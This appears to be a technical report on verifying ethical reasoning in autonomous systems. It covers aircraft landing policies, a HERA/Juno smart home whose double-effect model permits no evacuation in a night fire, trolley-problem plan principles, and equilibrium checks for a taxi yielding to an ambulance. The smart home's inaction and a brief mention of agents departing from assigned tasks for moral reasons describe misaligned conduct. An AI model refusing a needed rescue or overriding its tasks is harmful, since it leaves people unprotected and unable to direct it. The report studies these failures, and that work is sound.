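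The first check tests whether the program applies its policy correctly, while the landing check can also reveal a mistake in the policy. In a third scenario from 2013, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue straight into a manned aircraft. It turns left. But the code printed for this scenario numbers the ranks backwards, presumably because of a misprint, so that hitting the manned aircraft is the least grave violation. If a real program had the ranks backwards, the unmanned aircraft would hit the manned one and still pass the first check, because it would be following its policy. It would fail a check that it turns left in this scenario.

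For the intruder scenario, the 2013 paper gives the formulas themselves. With G for "always" and B for "the agent believes", each has roughly this form:

G(B(the chosen plan violates *p*) → B(every untried plan violates *p* or something at least as grave)).

The checker proved four such formulas, one for each principle, in 21 to 25 seconds each. The model had only 54 states.

These four formulas are weaker than the full rule. Once turning left has failed, returning to base and making an emergency landing both risk a collision with another aircraft, the most serious violation in the scenario. The formulas would therefore allow the aircraft to choose the emergency landing, even though landing also violates two other principles. Dennis and colleagues say that checking more properties of this kind can establish that the aircraft always chooses the most ethical option.

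### "To the best of its beliefs"

The 2013 paper concludes that one can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices. The 2016 study is more careful, and says that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The aircraft is a belief-desire-intention agent, so the labels on the plans are among its beliefs, and the checker takes them as given. For the road, the difference is between these two properties:

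- G(road → ¬field): the aircraft never lands on the road when an empty field is available;
- G(road → ¬B field): the aircraft never lands on the road when it believes an empty field is available.

The proof establishes that the aircraft chooses correctly given what it believes about its options. If there is an empty field behind a hill and the aircraft doesn't know about it, the aircraft may land on the road and the property still holds. More seriously, the planner may have labelled a field as empty although children are playing in the long grass. The aircraft lands there because, as far as it can tell, this violates no principle. The proof is still correct, and after the accident investigators could use it to focus on the sensors, the map or the planner instead of the program that compares plans.

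### Who labels the plans

A person or a program has to label each plan with the principles it violates. This was easy in the aircraft study because the researchers wrote a stand-in planner for each scenario that returned plans already labelled. A real aircraft would have to work out from cameras, maps and radio messages whether a field has people in it.

The researchers later raised this problem themselves. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) looked at the machines built to reason about ethics, including their own. In the published case studies, the information came from very simple mechanisms or from an "oracle" that supplied it in the right form. They call this part of the field particularly under-explored. Dennis and Slavkovik add that researchers seldom state that they assume such information will be available.

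Different labels need different kinds of evidence. A simulation can predict a collision, but it is of little use for predicting whether an action will restrict someone's freedom. Dennis and Fisher therefore proposed a separate program for each kind of concern, such as safety or privacy, and a central arbiter that compares the plans. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from testing the accuracy of the other programs. This division is sensible, but Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that it doesn't solve any of the problems by itself. Five years later, *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) still listed how to get the information needed to start ethical reasoning as an open question.

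Some labels contain a moral judgement, so better sensors would not be enough to assign them. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user's decision. Their program rejects the action only if something else has already classified it as manipulation.

For the aircraft, the judgement is how much risk warrants a label. No field is certain to be empty, so if the planner added the label about people whenever there was any chance of hitting someone, every site would have it. The sites would then tie at rank 5 and the aircraft would choose by the lower ranks, which could mean landing in a crowd to avoid a power line. If the planner added the label only above some threshold, the aircraft would ignore any danger to people below it. Dennis and Fisher say it is not yet clear how far labels should record severity and uncertainty.

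### Forbidding actions instead of ranking them

Ghosh and Smith adapted their take-off example from the 2016 study, but their three labels (obligatory, permissible and forbidden) involve no ranking. For example, moving forward into take-off is obligatory if there is no obstacle. Their algorithm starts with a model in which every state leads to every other. Each time it deletes a forbidden transition, it adds a loop that keeps the aircraft in the same state.

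Five of their six questions to the model checker ask only whether some suitable run exists. A positive answer shows that a permitted route exists, but not that the aircraft will follow it, so it doesn't show that an action is adequate.

The loop makes sense on a runway, where the aircraft can stop in front of an obstacle, but it would not work for the emergency landing. If the labels forbade landing near power lines, among people or on a road, and no empty field was available, the only run left in the model would keep the aircraft in the air forever, whereas a real aircraft would run out of fuel. With a ranked policy, the aircraft can still choose where to land, though the designers first have to decide how the harms compare.

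Fixed labels also cause trouble when the surroundings change. Ghosh and Smith's 2025 paper left models of several aircraft and uncertainty about the environment to future work. According to Drechsler and Plump, their 2026 follow-up, *Model Abstractions for Verification of Ethical Autonomous System*, accounts for changing contexts and several agents, and demonstrates the method on a drone.

The ranked policies have the same problem. The 2013 prototype relied on the designers knowing every context in advance and on the aircraft being in only one at a time. But another aircraft could cross its path during an emergency landing. Suppose the landing policy ranks damage to infrastructure as worse than damage to the unmanned aircraft, and the avoidance policy ranks hitting another aircraft as worse than damage to the unmanned aircraft. Neither policy ranks damage to infrastructure against hitting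 another aircraft, so the program can't choose between a plan that risks one and a plan that risks the other.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving each context a logical formula, so that the context's values apply when its formula is true. Contexts that can apply together must not assign conflicting values to the same thing. This prevents contradictions, but the facts that make a formula true still come from outside the agent. If the aircraft wrongly believes that it is over farmland, it will apply the values for farmland.

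## A smart home that refused to evacuate people from a fire

The aircraft's program compares landings by the principles they would violate and ignores how the harm comes about, which many people think also matters. A doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that could shorten the patient's life, but may not give a lethal dose to end the pain. The principle of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, is meant to explain the difference. Under this principle, an act with both a good and a bad effect can be permissible if the agent intends only the good effect and does not use the bad one to bring it about.

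Some researchers from the aircraft study put this principle into a program for a smart home. In a model with a fire at night, the program rejected evacuation because people needed light to get out and the lights use electricity.

### Five conditions and a test for causes

The smart home's moral reasoning comes from HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"). *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes it as a software library that can evaluate the same action by several moral principles. A modeller lists the available actions, their possible consequences and a rule for when each consequence occurs. The modeller also assigns each action and consequence a number, the utility *u*, for how good or bad it is, and records what the agent intends by each action.

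HERA's model checker works out whether a principle's formula is true of an action and, if it is false, which parts failed. The model covers a single decision, so there are no long runs to search. For double effect, the formula has five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral: u(act) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends nothing bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. The agent intends something good: u(c) > 0 for at least one intended consequence c.
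4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: no consequence with u < 0 causes one with u > 0.
5. The good outweighs the bad: the utilities of the consequences add up to more than 0.

Condition 4 requires a definition of "causes". HERA uses the but-for test, adapted from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on causation. Under this test, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To apply it, the program sets the supposed cause to false, ignoring the rule that normally determines it, then recomputes everything that depends on it and checks whether the effect still happens.

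In one of HERA's examples, a care robot looks after Mr Smith, an elderly man who won't exercise. The robot tells him that it will end up in the junkyard unless it can motivate him. This is a lie, but he believes it, starts exercising and becomes healthy. His false belief has utility −1 and his health +5. The robot intends only his health and the total is 4, so the lie meets every condition except the fourth. Without the false belief, he would not have been motivated to exercise and become healthy, so the belief is a bad means to a good end. Double effect therefore forbids the lie, while the utilitarian principle, which depends only on total utility, permits it.

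The but-for test gives a stranger result for an overloaded boat. The boat will sink and drown all four people in it unless the crew throw the biggest one overboard. That man would have died anyway, so by this test the throw doesn't cause his death, and HERA classes it as permissible under double effect. Few people would agree that the throw didn't kill him, though some would accept it because he was going to drown. Halpern has more elaborate definitions of causation for awkward cases, but Lindner and colleagues considered those definitions unnecessary for their purposes.

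### The fire

In their 2021 work on changing contexts, Dennis and colleagues built HERA into Juno, a system for belief-desire-intention agents. Juno repeatedly takes in new information, builds a HERA model of the current situation and gets back a list of permissible actions. It then performs one of them, or does nothing if the list is empty.

Dennis and Fisher published a simplified double-effect model of a Juno smart home in 2024. It is night and the house is on fire. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Four rules determine what happens:

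- the lights are on if the house turns them on;
- people can see if the lights are on or it is daylight;
- people leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see;
- people are safe if they leave or there is no danger in the house.

Having the lights on has utility −1 because they use resources, and people being safe has utility 10. The house intends the lights to be on when it turns them on, and intends people to leave when it attempts an evacuation.

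If the moral requirement φ is that everyone ends up safe, doing both is the only adequate option, so it is necessary. Dennis and Fisher expected the house to choose it, but the principle of double effect ruled it out. They attribute this to condition 4. Lights let people see, seeing lets them leave, and leaving makes them safe, so something bad is a means to the rescue.

That explanation is correct but incomplete. The following check of the published model is this report's own calculation, not Dennis and Fisher's. It assumes that a fire means danger, a rule that appears in Dennis's 2023 slides but not in the 2024 model. It also gives utility 0 to anything without a listed utility, and assumes that doing both actions combines their intentions.

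1. *The act itself* passes, because neither action has a negative utility of its own.
2. *Nothing bad intended* fails, because the house intends the lights to be on and that has utility −1.
3. *Something good intended* fails, because the house intends only the lights (−1) and people leaving (0). Safety has utility 10 but is not among the intended consequences.
4. *No bad means* fails, because without the lights nobody sees, leaves or is safe.
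5. *Good outweighs bad* passes, because −1 + 10 = 9.

The other three options fail as well:

| Option at night | What happens | Total utility | Conditions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | People stay in danger | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Lights only | People can see but stay in danger | −1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Evacuation attempt only | Nobody can see to leave | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Both | People leave and are safe | 9 | 2, 3, 4 |

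The first row is open to dispute, because HERA treats doing nothing as outside the principle's scope, but the outcome is the same either way. Juno has no permissible action to perform, so it does nothing and the people stay in the fire. Raising the value of their safety from 10 to a million wouldn't change this, because only condition 5 weighs good against bad.

Condition 3 fails even when the lights stay off. If the fire breaks out at noon, the house can evacuate people without turning on the lights, for a total utility of 10. But the only intended consequence is that people leave, which has utility 0, so the evacuation is still impermissible under the published model. The full model may have listed safety as an intended consequence, but someone who read only the explanation about the lights would not know to check.

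In her 2023 slides, Dennis summarised the principle as requiring a positive balance and forbidding any intended negative consequence, which suggests that condition 2 was the problem. She also assigned a utility of −1 to people leaving the house. That would make leaving a bad means to safety at any time of day, unless the negative utility is removed during a fire, as it is in the 2021 case study.

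The but-for test also has the odd result that the lights count as a bad means only when somebody needs them. If the house turned on the lights at noon while evacuating people, the lights would pass condition 4, because people could see without them.

### Moving the cost of the lights

According to Dennis and Fisher, the researchers behind the 2021 work couldn't agree on how to resolve the example. They are now inclined to treat the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have utility 0, and a new consequence, "resources used", would have utility −1. Using resources doesn't itself help anyone see, so the bad consequence is no longer a means to anything.

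This removes the problem that Dennis and Fisher identified, but the same hand calculation shows that it doesn't make the evacuation permissible:

| Condition | Published model | Cost moved | Cost moved, only safety intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Act itself not bad | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Something good intended | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 4. No bad means | Fail | Pass | Pass |
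| 5. Good outweighs bad | Pass | Pass | Pass |

After the repair, the model still contains no intended outcome with positive utility, so the modeller also has to record that the evacuation is intended to make people safe.

For condition 2, Dennis and Fisher's text requires intended consequences to have utility of at least zero, but their formula requires more than zero. Under the formula, moving the negative utility to electricity consumption isn't enough to satisfy condition 2 either, because the lights and people leaving both have utility 0. Making safety the only intended consequence satisfies both versions. The 2021 paper already contained a smart-home model that assigned negative utility to electricity consumption and made safety the system's only goal.

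The verdict changes only because the modeller attached the −1 to a different item. The lamp still uses the same electricity, and people still escape by the same route. The same change would let the care robot lie. If the modeller gives Mr Smith's false belief utility 0 and adds a further consequence, "Mr Smith has been deceived", with utility −1, the lie passes all five conditions. An agent can almost always describe the harm as something slightly separate from the means, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of closeness.

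The repair is easier to defend for the lamp than for the lie. A lamp that used no electricity would get people out just as well, so using electricity is separate from giving light. Deceiving someone is hardly separate from giving them a false belief. HERA's formulas can't distinguish the two cases, so the modeller has to judge which separations are genuine.

One could also object to applying condition 4 to electricity at all. The condition is plausible when it forbids killing one person to save others, but much less so when it forbids using a little electricity to save them. A designer could use Juno's contexts to set the cost of the lights to zero during a fire. This might be the most natural fix, though the designer would also have to remember floods and break-ins, and safety would still have to be among the intended consequences.

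### Signing off a model that looks right

Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as a counterexample to some machine ethics researchers' argument that an explicit model of values needs no further verification. These researchers consider such a system "correct by construction" because the people it affects can read the values and priorities in the model and sign it off.

A resident would probably agree with each line of the model. Lights use some electricity, safety matters much more, and people need to see to get out. The principle seems reasonable too, since few people favour using bad means. The problem appears only when someone works out what the lines and the principle imply together. Dennis and Fisher had missed it themselves because they hadn't fully grasped the conditions, and they think many people without training in such reasoning would miss it too.

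Checking that the program applies double effect correctly would not find the fault, because the program did apply it correctly. Dennis and Fisher therefore also recommend testing scenarios where people already know the right answer, as in the check on the aircraft's landing sites. For the smart home, they used a verification tool for validation by trying to prove that the house always chooses to evacuate in a fire, day or night, whatever else is happening. The published model fails this check at once. The counterexample is a fire at night in which the house does nothing, which is easy for a resident to understand.

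The 2021 paper gives the property as a formula, in which D means "the agent tries to do":

G(B fire → F D evacuate).

The checker proved this for two versions of the house, one utilitarian and one based on Immanuel Kant's rule against using people merely as a means. It covered every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they could change. Dennis and colleagues did not report a proof for double effect.

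Even this property requires only that the house eventually try to evacuate people. Calling them to leave in complete darkness would satisfy it, even though nobody could get out, and "eventually" sets no time limit. A better requirement for the 2024 model would be that people are safe within a few minutes of the fire starting, but the model would then have to include time and people's behaviour.

Residents can't judge such a formula unless someone explains it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating verified properties into ordinary language so that people without a background in logic can check them against what they want. This seems more promising than asking them to approve the model line by line. Anyone could reject the sentence "If there is a fire at night, the house will do nothing," but someone must first think to check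 what the house does in a fire.

Learning people's values would not necessarily have helped the house find the mistake either. HERA can represent uncertainty about values by keeping several models and giving each a probability. In a toy example, a robot doesn't know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, so it starts with four equally likely models. It then sees one person praise a cake and another condemn a death. Under the utilitarian principle, its confidence that baking is permissible rises from 50% to 80%, but it is still 20% confident that killing is permissible. Further observations could improve these figures. In the smart home, however, the values were sensible from the start, and the faults lay in where the negative value was attached and what the house intended. Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

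Residents would also have to approve the principle itself. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, describe a house shortly before Christmas. A video game would keep a child quiet but is bad for the child. The mother has presents to wrap but would rather watch television. Three principles lead to three different choices:

- The utilitarian house turns on the game, and the mother watches her programme, which has a higher utility than wrapping.
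- The Kantian house turns on the game and reminds her about the presents. It uses the child's quiet as a means, but the child also benefits from the wrapping.
- The double-effect house does nothing, because both other options use something bad to achieve something good.

All three houses have the same information about the family. Most parents could probably choose one to live in, but they might find it hard to name the principle they were choosing.

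### From single actions to plans

The smart home evaluated turning on the lights and evacuating people as one action. A robot that works for hours can't evaluate everything it does as one action, but judging each step separately would also give wrong results. Turning on the lights has only negative utility by itself, so a utilitarian who judged it alone would reject it, although it makes the rescue possible.

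In their 2019 work on plans, Lindner and colleagues therefore judge the whole sequence. A plan is a list of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, while outside events, such as a tram moving forward, happen at fixed times. Facts and actions have utilities, and the value of a plan is the sum of the utilities of all the facts in its final state. They define six principles:

- *Deontological*: no action in the plan is bad in itself.
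- *Utilitarian*: no state that the agent could have reached has a higher value than the final state.
- *Do no harm*: every bad fact in the final state would still be there if the agent had skipped any of its actions, in any combination.
- *Asimovian*: no other plan would have avoided any bad fact in the final state. This is stricter than do no harm, because it also forbids letting harm happen.
- *No instrumental harm*: no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
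- *Double effect*: the plan passes the deontological and no-instrumental-harm tests, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state has positive value.

They apply these tests to two versions of the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot made famous. In the first, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. In both, one death saves five lives, and acting has a value of 4 while doing nothing has a value of −4. Pushing the man also has a utility of −1 as an action, which counts only under the deontological test.

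The table below gives Lindner and colleagues' verdicts for the two tram cases. The last two columns were calculated for this report and cover the plan "turn on the lights, then evacuate", with safety as the goal.

| Principle | Pull lever | Push man | Evacuate, cost on lights | Evacuate, cost moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
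| Do no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No instrumental harm | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Double effect | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permissible |

When the harm is assigned to the lights, the evacuation gets the same verdict as pushing the man off the bridge under the principles of no instrumental harm and double effect. Once the harm is moved off the lights, the evacuation gets the same verdict as pulling the lever under every principle. Moving the harm is enough because this version of double effect is defined by the goal, which is safety, rather than by a separate list of intentions.

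The "do no harm" principle forbids the evacuation in both cases, because turning on the lights uses electricity that would otherwise have been saved. The principle does not weigh one harm against another, so modellers can use it only if they reserve negative utilities for serious harms.

The Asimovian principle does even worse. In the tram cases it gives no guidance, because it forbids both acting, which leads to one avoidable death, and doing nothing, which leads to five. In the burning house it permits doing nothing. The model assigns utility 10 to people being safe but no negative utility to their being in danger, so the final state contains no bad fact when the house leaves them in the fire. If danger had utility −10, doing nothing would also be forbidden, and the house, like the bystander in the tram cases, would have no permissible plan.

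These principles test for harm only in the final state, whereas a requirement such as G¬collision applies to every state of a run. A care robot that locked a resident in a bedroom all night and unlocked the door in the morning could pass all six tests, as long as locking the door was not bad in itself and no better action was available. The modeller can prevent this by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true afterwards, but has to remember to add it.

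Agents that follow different principles also act differently while carrying out a plan. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes agents that depart from their assigned tasks for moral reasons, and compares them in a small simulated search and rescue. Agents that reasoned only about utility made more unplanned rescues but sometimes sacrificed the assigned task, while those that reasoned only about norms never broke a norm but made no unplanned rescues.

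### What counts as a means in a long plan

Longer plans make it harder to define a means. In an earlier version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues criticise a definition under which one effect is a means to a later one if an action between them depends on the first. Suppose a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob before Alice. Serving Bob depends on Bob wanting tea, and Alice gets her tea afterwards, so Bob's wish counts as a means to Alice's tea under this definition. The but-for test avoids this mistake, because Alice would still have got her tea if the announcement hadn't made Bob want any.

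Testing one effect at a time isn't enough either. If a robot turns on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can find an object, they can still find it when the light from one source is removed, because the other still lights the room, so the test has to remove both. But removing every occurrence doesn't always work. If a plan presses a light switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light as it was at the end, while removing one changes it. Lindner and colleagues therefore count something as a means if removing *some* combination of its occurrences would prevent the goal.

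This catches the lamp and candle cases, but it doesn't change the verdict in the boat case. The big man drowns whether or not the crew throw him overboard, so even the "do no harm" principle permits throwing him.

### How hard it is to check a plan

Each additional action in a plan doubles the number of possible sets of actions to skip, so a plan with ten actions has 1,024 sets and one with thirty has more than a billion. A well-designed program may not need to try them all, so Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard each principle is to check in the worst case.

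The deontological test is easy. The program looks at each action once, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

Checking whether a plan satisfies do no harm, no instrumental harm or double effect is *co-NP-complete*. If a plan violates do no harm, one suitable set of skipped actions is enough to prove it, and a program can quickly simulate the plan without them. Proving that no such set exists is hard. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Of the five conditions of double effect, only condition 4 is hard to check.

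The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are *PSPACE-complete*, which computer scientists believe is harder still. These tests compare a plan with everything else the agent could have done, whereas do no harm compares it only with shortened versions of itself. Lindner and colleagues prove the utilitarian result by showing that the test can determine whether any planning problem has a solution. They add two actions to the problem. The first is always available and earns one point. The second earns another point, but only after the agent has solved the problem. The plan "take the first point" passes the utilitarian test exactly when the problem has no solution, because otherwise the agent could have earned two points.

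These results concern the worst case, and a house with only two possible actions is easy to check under any principle. The results also depend on how Lindner and colleagues define the principles. A utilitarian who compared only three candidate plans would need little more than three additions, but couldn't be sure of having chosen the best plan available.

The results also assume that each plan has exactly one outcome. Outside events follow a fixed timetable, and nobody else in the model makes choices. These assumptions suit a runaway tram, but a plan that depends on other drivers getting out of the way can have many outcomes.

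## Making way for an ambulance when other drivers have their own aims

A checker that allows for everything other people in traffic could physically do will reject almost any plan. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) illustrates this with a self-driving car whose first priority is that nobody dies and whose second is to get its passenger from A to B. If every other driver might be part of a conspiracy to kill the passenger, the best plan under these priorities is to keep the car locked in the garage.

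It is reasonable to demand that some machines cope with anything. Brice mentions a hospital lift, which should reach every floor people call it to even if a mischievous child keeps pressing the button for floor 1. A car held to that standard couldn't go anywhere. Rational verification relaxes the standard by considering only what other agents would do in pursuit of their own aims.

Rational verification requires knowing the other drivers' aims. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, argue that identifying what a person or a complex robot is trying to achieve may be easier than modelling how they will behave. That is plausible for drivers, who mostly want to reach their destinations without crashing.

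### Strategies, preferences and equilibria

A model for rational verification contains strategies and preferences as well as states and transitions. A strategy is a rule that selects an agent's next action based on everything that has happened so far. If every agent has a strategy and nothing is left to chance, only one run can happen.

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) uses two kinds of preferences to rank runs. In the first, an agent has a goal written in temporal logic. It prefers any run on which the goal is true to any run on which it is false, and is otherwise indifferent. In the second, each state gives the agent a number of points, and the agent wants the highest long-run average.

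Let σ be a choice of strategies, one for each agent, and let uᵢ(σ) be agent i's payoff from the resulting run. Then σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every other strategy s that i could use,

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ with i's strategy replaced by s).

We can then check whether a moral requirement φ holds in *some* Nash equilibrium and whether it holds in *all* of them. If φ holds in some equilibrium, we know only that things could go well. An action is adequate only if φ holds in all of them, because φ has to hold on every run under consideration.

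In both questions, the machine under test is one more agent pursuing its own preferences. In Brice's version, it is an agent called Leader with a fixed strategy, such as the program of a self-driving car. The other agents respond, and their response is rational if none of them could gain by changing strategy alone. Leader passes if its payoff is above a given threshold for every rational response. To check φ this way, we can give Leader a payoff of 1 if φ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and set the threshold at ½.

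Leader's program may leave some choices open. Brice handles this by building the program's memory into the game, so that Leader can only do what the program allows. He then adds a fictional player called Demon, who makes the open choices. Demon's payoff is always 0, so every choice Demon makes counts as rational, and the check covers every way of completing the program. The construction also turns the Leader question into the simpler question of whether all equilibria of the new game meet the threshold.

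### A taxi, an ambulance and a car

This example and its payoffs are invented. A self-driving taxi reaches a junction that only one vehicle can cross at a time. An ambulance and a car are arriving from two other directions. The moral requirement φ is that the ambulance passes first. The taxi can cross first, stop clear of both lanes, or stop where it blocks the car's lane.

If the taxi stops clear, the ambulance and the car each decide at the same moment whether to go or wait. The table lists the ambulance's payoff first, then the car's.

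| | Car goes | Car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambulance goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Ambulance waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver would like to go first, but would rather go second than have nobody move, and wants above all to avoid a crash.

An ordinary model checker would reject all three of the taxi's options because none is adequate against everything the others might do. Driving on first violates φ whatever the others do. If the taxi stops clear, the car may go first. If the taxi blocks the car's lane, the ambulance may still wait.

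Now suppose the other two drivers choose rationally rather than at random. If the taxi stops clear, there are two equilibria. In one, the ambulance goes and the car waits. Neither driver switches, because the ambulance's payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it waited, and the car's would drop from 1 to −10 if it went. In the other, the car goes and the ambulance waits, and again each would do worse by switching. If both wait or both go, either driver could gain by switching, so those outcomes are not equilibria.

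If the taxi blocks the car's lane, the car has to wait. The ambulance gets 2 by going and 0 by waiting, so it goes, and this is the only equilibrium.

| Taxi's action | φ on every possible run? | φ in some equilibrium? | φ in every equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on first | No | No | No |
| Stop clear | No | Yes | No |
| Block the car's lane | No | Yes | Yes |

Blocking the lane is adequate against rational behaviour and neither alternative is, so it is necessary.

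The taxi's role as Leader matters here. If it were instead an ordinary player that always gained most by driving on first, it would do so in every equilibrium, and φ would fail in all of them. That result would describe how a selfish taxi behaves, but a regulator who has the taxi's program wants to know whether that program is acceptable.

The result also depends on the ambulance driver being able to see that the taxi has blocked the car's lane. A driver who can't see this might wait in case the car goes.

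### Other ideas of what is rational

So far the drivers have not chosen at random. If they can, stopping clear produces a third equilibrium. Suppose the car goes with probability p. The ambulance then expects

2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p

from going and p from waiting. These are equal when p = 2/13, and the ambulance then has no reason to prefer either. The same calculation applies to the car. So if each goes with probability 2/13, neither can gain by changing.

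In this *mixed equilibrium*, both vehicles wait about 72% of the time, and the ambulance and the car each go first about 13% of the time. They crash with probability (2/13)² = 4/169, or about 2.4%. Each driver's expected payoff is only 0.15, less than either would get by always letting the other go first.

Stopping clear had already failed under φ, so the mixed equilibrium does not change whether the taxi may do it. But if the requirement were only that nobody crashes, stopping clear would satisfy it in both equilibria without randomness and violate it in the mixed one.

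The mixed equilibrium assumes that drivers care about their average payoff. Brice points out that this makes sense for someone who plays the same game many times, but that it ignores some players' aversion to risk. Brice would rather have €1 than a lottery with a 99% chance of losing €100 and a 1% chance of winning €10,000, although both are worth €1 on average. Brice therefore also studies players who judge a strategy by the worst result that has any chance of happening. Two drivers like this would never settle into the mixed equilibrium, because going could give a driver −10 while the worst result of waiting is 0, so only the two equilibria without a crash remain.

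The order of decisions also matters. Suppose the ambulance decides first and the car's driver sees what it does. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which the car goes first. The driver's strategy is to go no matter what, so the ambulance waits to avoid a crash. But this equilibrium relies on what game theorists call a non-credible threat, one the driver would not carry out. If the ambulance did go, the driver would prefer waiting (1) to crashing (−10).

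A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to be an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. If the ambulance decides first, the car must wait if the ambulance goes and go if the ambulance waits. The ambulance knows this, so it goes. By the same reasoning, the car goes first if it decides first.

The verdict on stopping clear therefore depends on which idea of rationality the modeller chooses:

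| What the other drivers are like | Nobody crashes | Ambulance passes first |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, no random choices | Pass | Fail |
| Nash, random choices allowed | Fail | Fail |
| As above, but drivers judge by the worst result | Pass | Fail |
| Subgame-perfect, ambulance decides first | Pass | Pass |
| Subgame-perfect, car decides first | Pass | Fail |

In the fourth row, stopping clear is adequate, so blocking the car's lane is no longer necessary. The junction and the payoffs are the same, and the only changes are who decides first and which threats count.

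*Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) instead treats everyone else as a single agent with several objectives. This agent is rational if it achieves a set of objectives that it could not enlarge without giving one up. If the objectives are that the ambulance gets through and that the car gets through, a crash is irrational, but either vehicle may go first. Treating the vehicles as one agent might make sense if both take orders from the same control room, but it is harder to justify for two strangers.

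### Programs that look for equilibria

*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes a program called EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment. The user describes what each agent can do, gives each agent a goal in temporal logic, and adds a claim to check. EVE can determine whether the system has any Nash equilibria and whether the claim holds in some or all of them. It can also construct the strategies that form an equilibrium.

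In an equilibrium, an agent that fails to achieve its goal must have no way to do better. The search can consider each possible set of losers, the agents that fail to achieve their goals. For each loser, it finds the states from which all the other agents together could stop that agent from ever reaching its goal. It then looks for a run on which any departure by a loser leads into one of that loser's blocking states. Such a run is an equilibrium because the others can threaten to block any loser that departs from it. To find the blocking states, EVE solves *parity games*, two-player games in which the winner depends on which numbered states recur forever.

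Goals in EVE are either achieved or not, so the result of the junction example can depend heavily on which goal the modeller gives each driver. If the goal is to pass first, a crash is a Nash equilibrium, because both drivers fail but neither would pass first by waiting instead. If the goal is just to get through, a crash is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get through by letting the other go first. Both goals sound reasonable, and a modeller might not notice the difference until the checker reported a crash as rational behaviour.

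EVE also assumes that agents have complete information and don't choose at random, so it can't find the mixed equilibrium. PRISM-games, an extension of the PRISM model checker used for the robot on the grid, handles probabilities and graded payoffs. *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) added *correlated equilibria* to PRISM-games. In a correlated equilibrium, players see signals, as drivers do at a traffic light, and each does best by following their signal as long as the others follow theirs.

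They give an example with three cars at a junction. Car 2's path crosses those of cars 1 and 3, which can safely go together. A car that gets across without an accident receives 5 and one that gives way normally receives −5, but if all three give way they each receive −10. An accident costs 100 or 1,000, depending on who had right of way. The example has several equilibria, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues choose between them in two ways:

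- *Highest total payoff.* Car 2 gives way and the others go, for payoffs of 5, −5 and 5.
- *Smallest difference between payoffs.* Without a signal, the fairest Nash equilibrium has car 1 always giving way, car 2 doing so 86% of the time and car 3 nearly 99% of the time. The payoffs are close together, but all three are below −9. With a signal that lets car 2 go half the time and the other two go the other half, everyone expects 0.

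The fairest Nash equilibrium leaves every driver worse off than the one with the highest total payoff. This illustrates a familiar objection to equality as a moral ideal, that inequality can be reduced by making everyone worse off.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues then make car 2's driver reckless by raising that driver's payoff for all three cars going at once from −1,000 to −4.5. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the other two drivers now give way. They report that the equilibria with signals don't change. By their own definition, these equilibria should change, because a reckless driver who sees a red light expects −5 from obeying it and −4.5 from going, and so has no reason to follow the signal.

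An ambulance's siren could work as such a signal. If it means that the ambulance goes and the car waits, neither driver gains by ignoring it. But the opposite meaning would also give an equilibrium, so the payoffs alone don't explain why people give way to ambulances.

A third program, described in *MCMAS-SLK* (2014), checks formulas in strategy logic, which can refer to strategies directly. The user can define a Nash equilibrium within the formula, as a situation in which no agent that fails to achieve its goal could have achieved it by changing only its own strategy. The same language can define other kinds of equilibrium and express what agents know. The main obstacle to better performance is the size of the data structures that represent sets of states.

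### How much computation it takes

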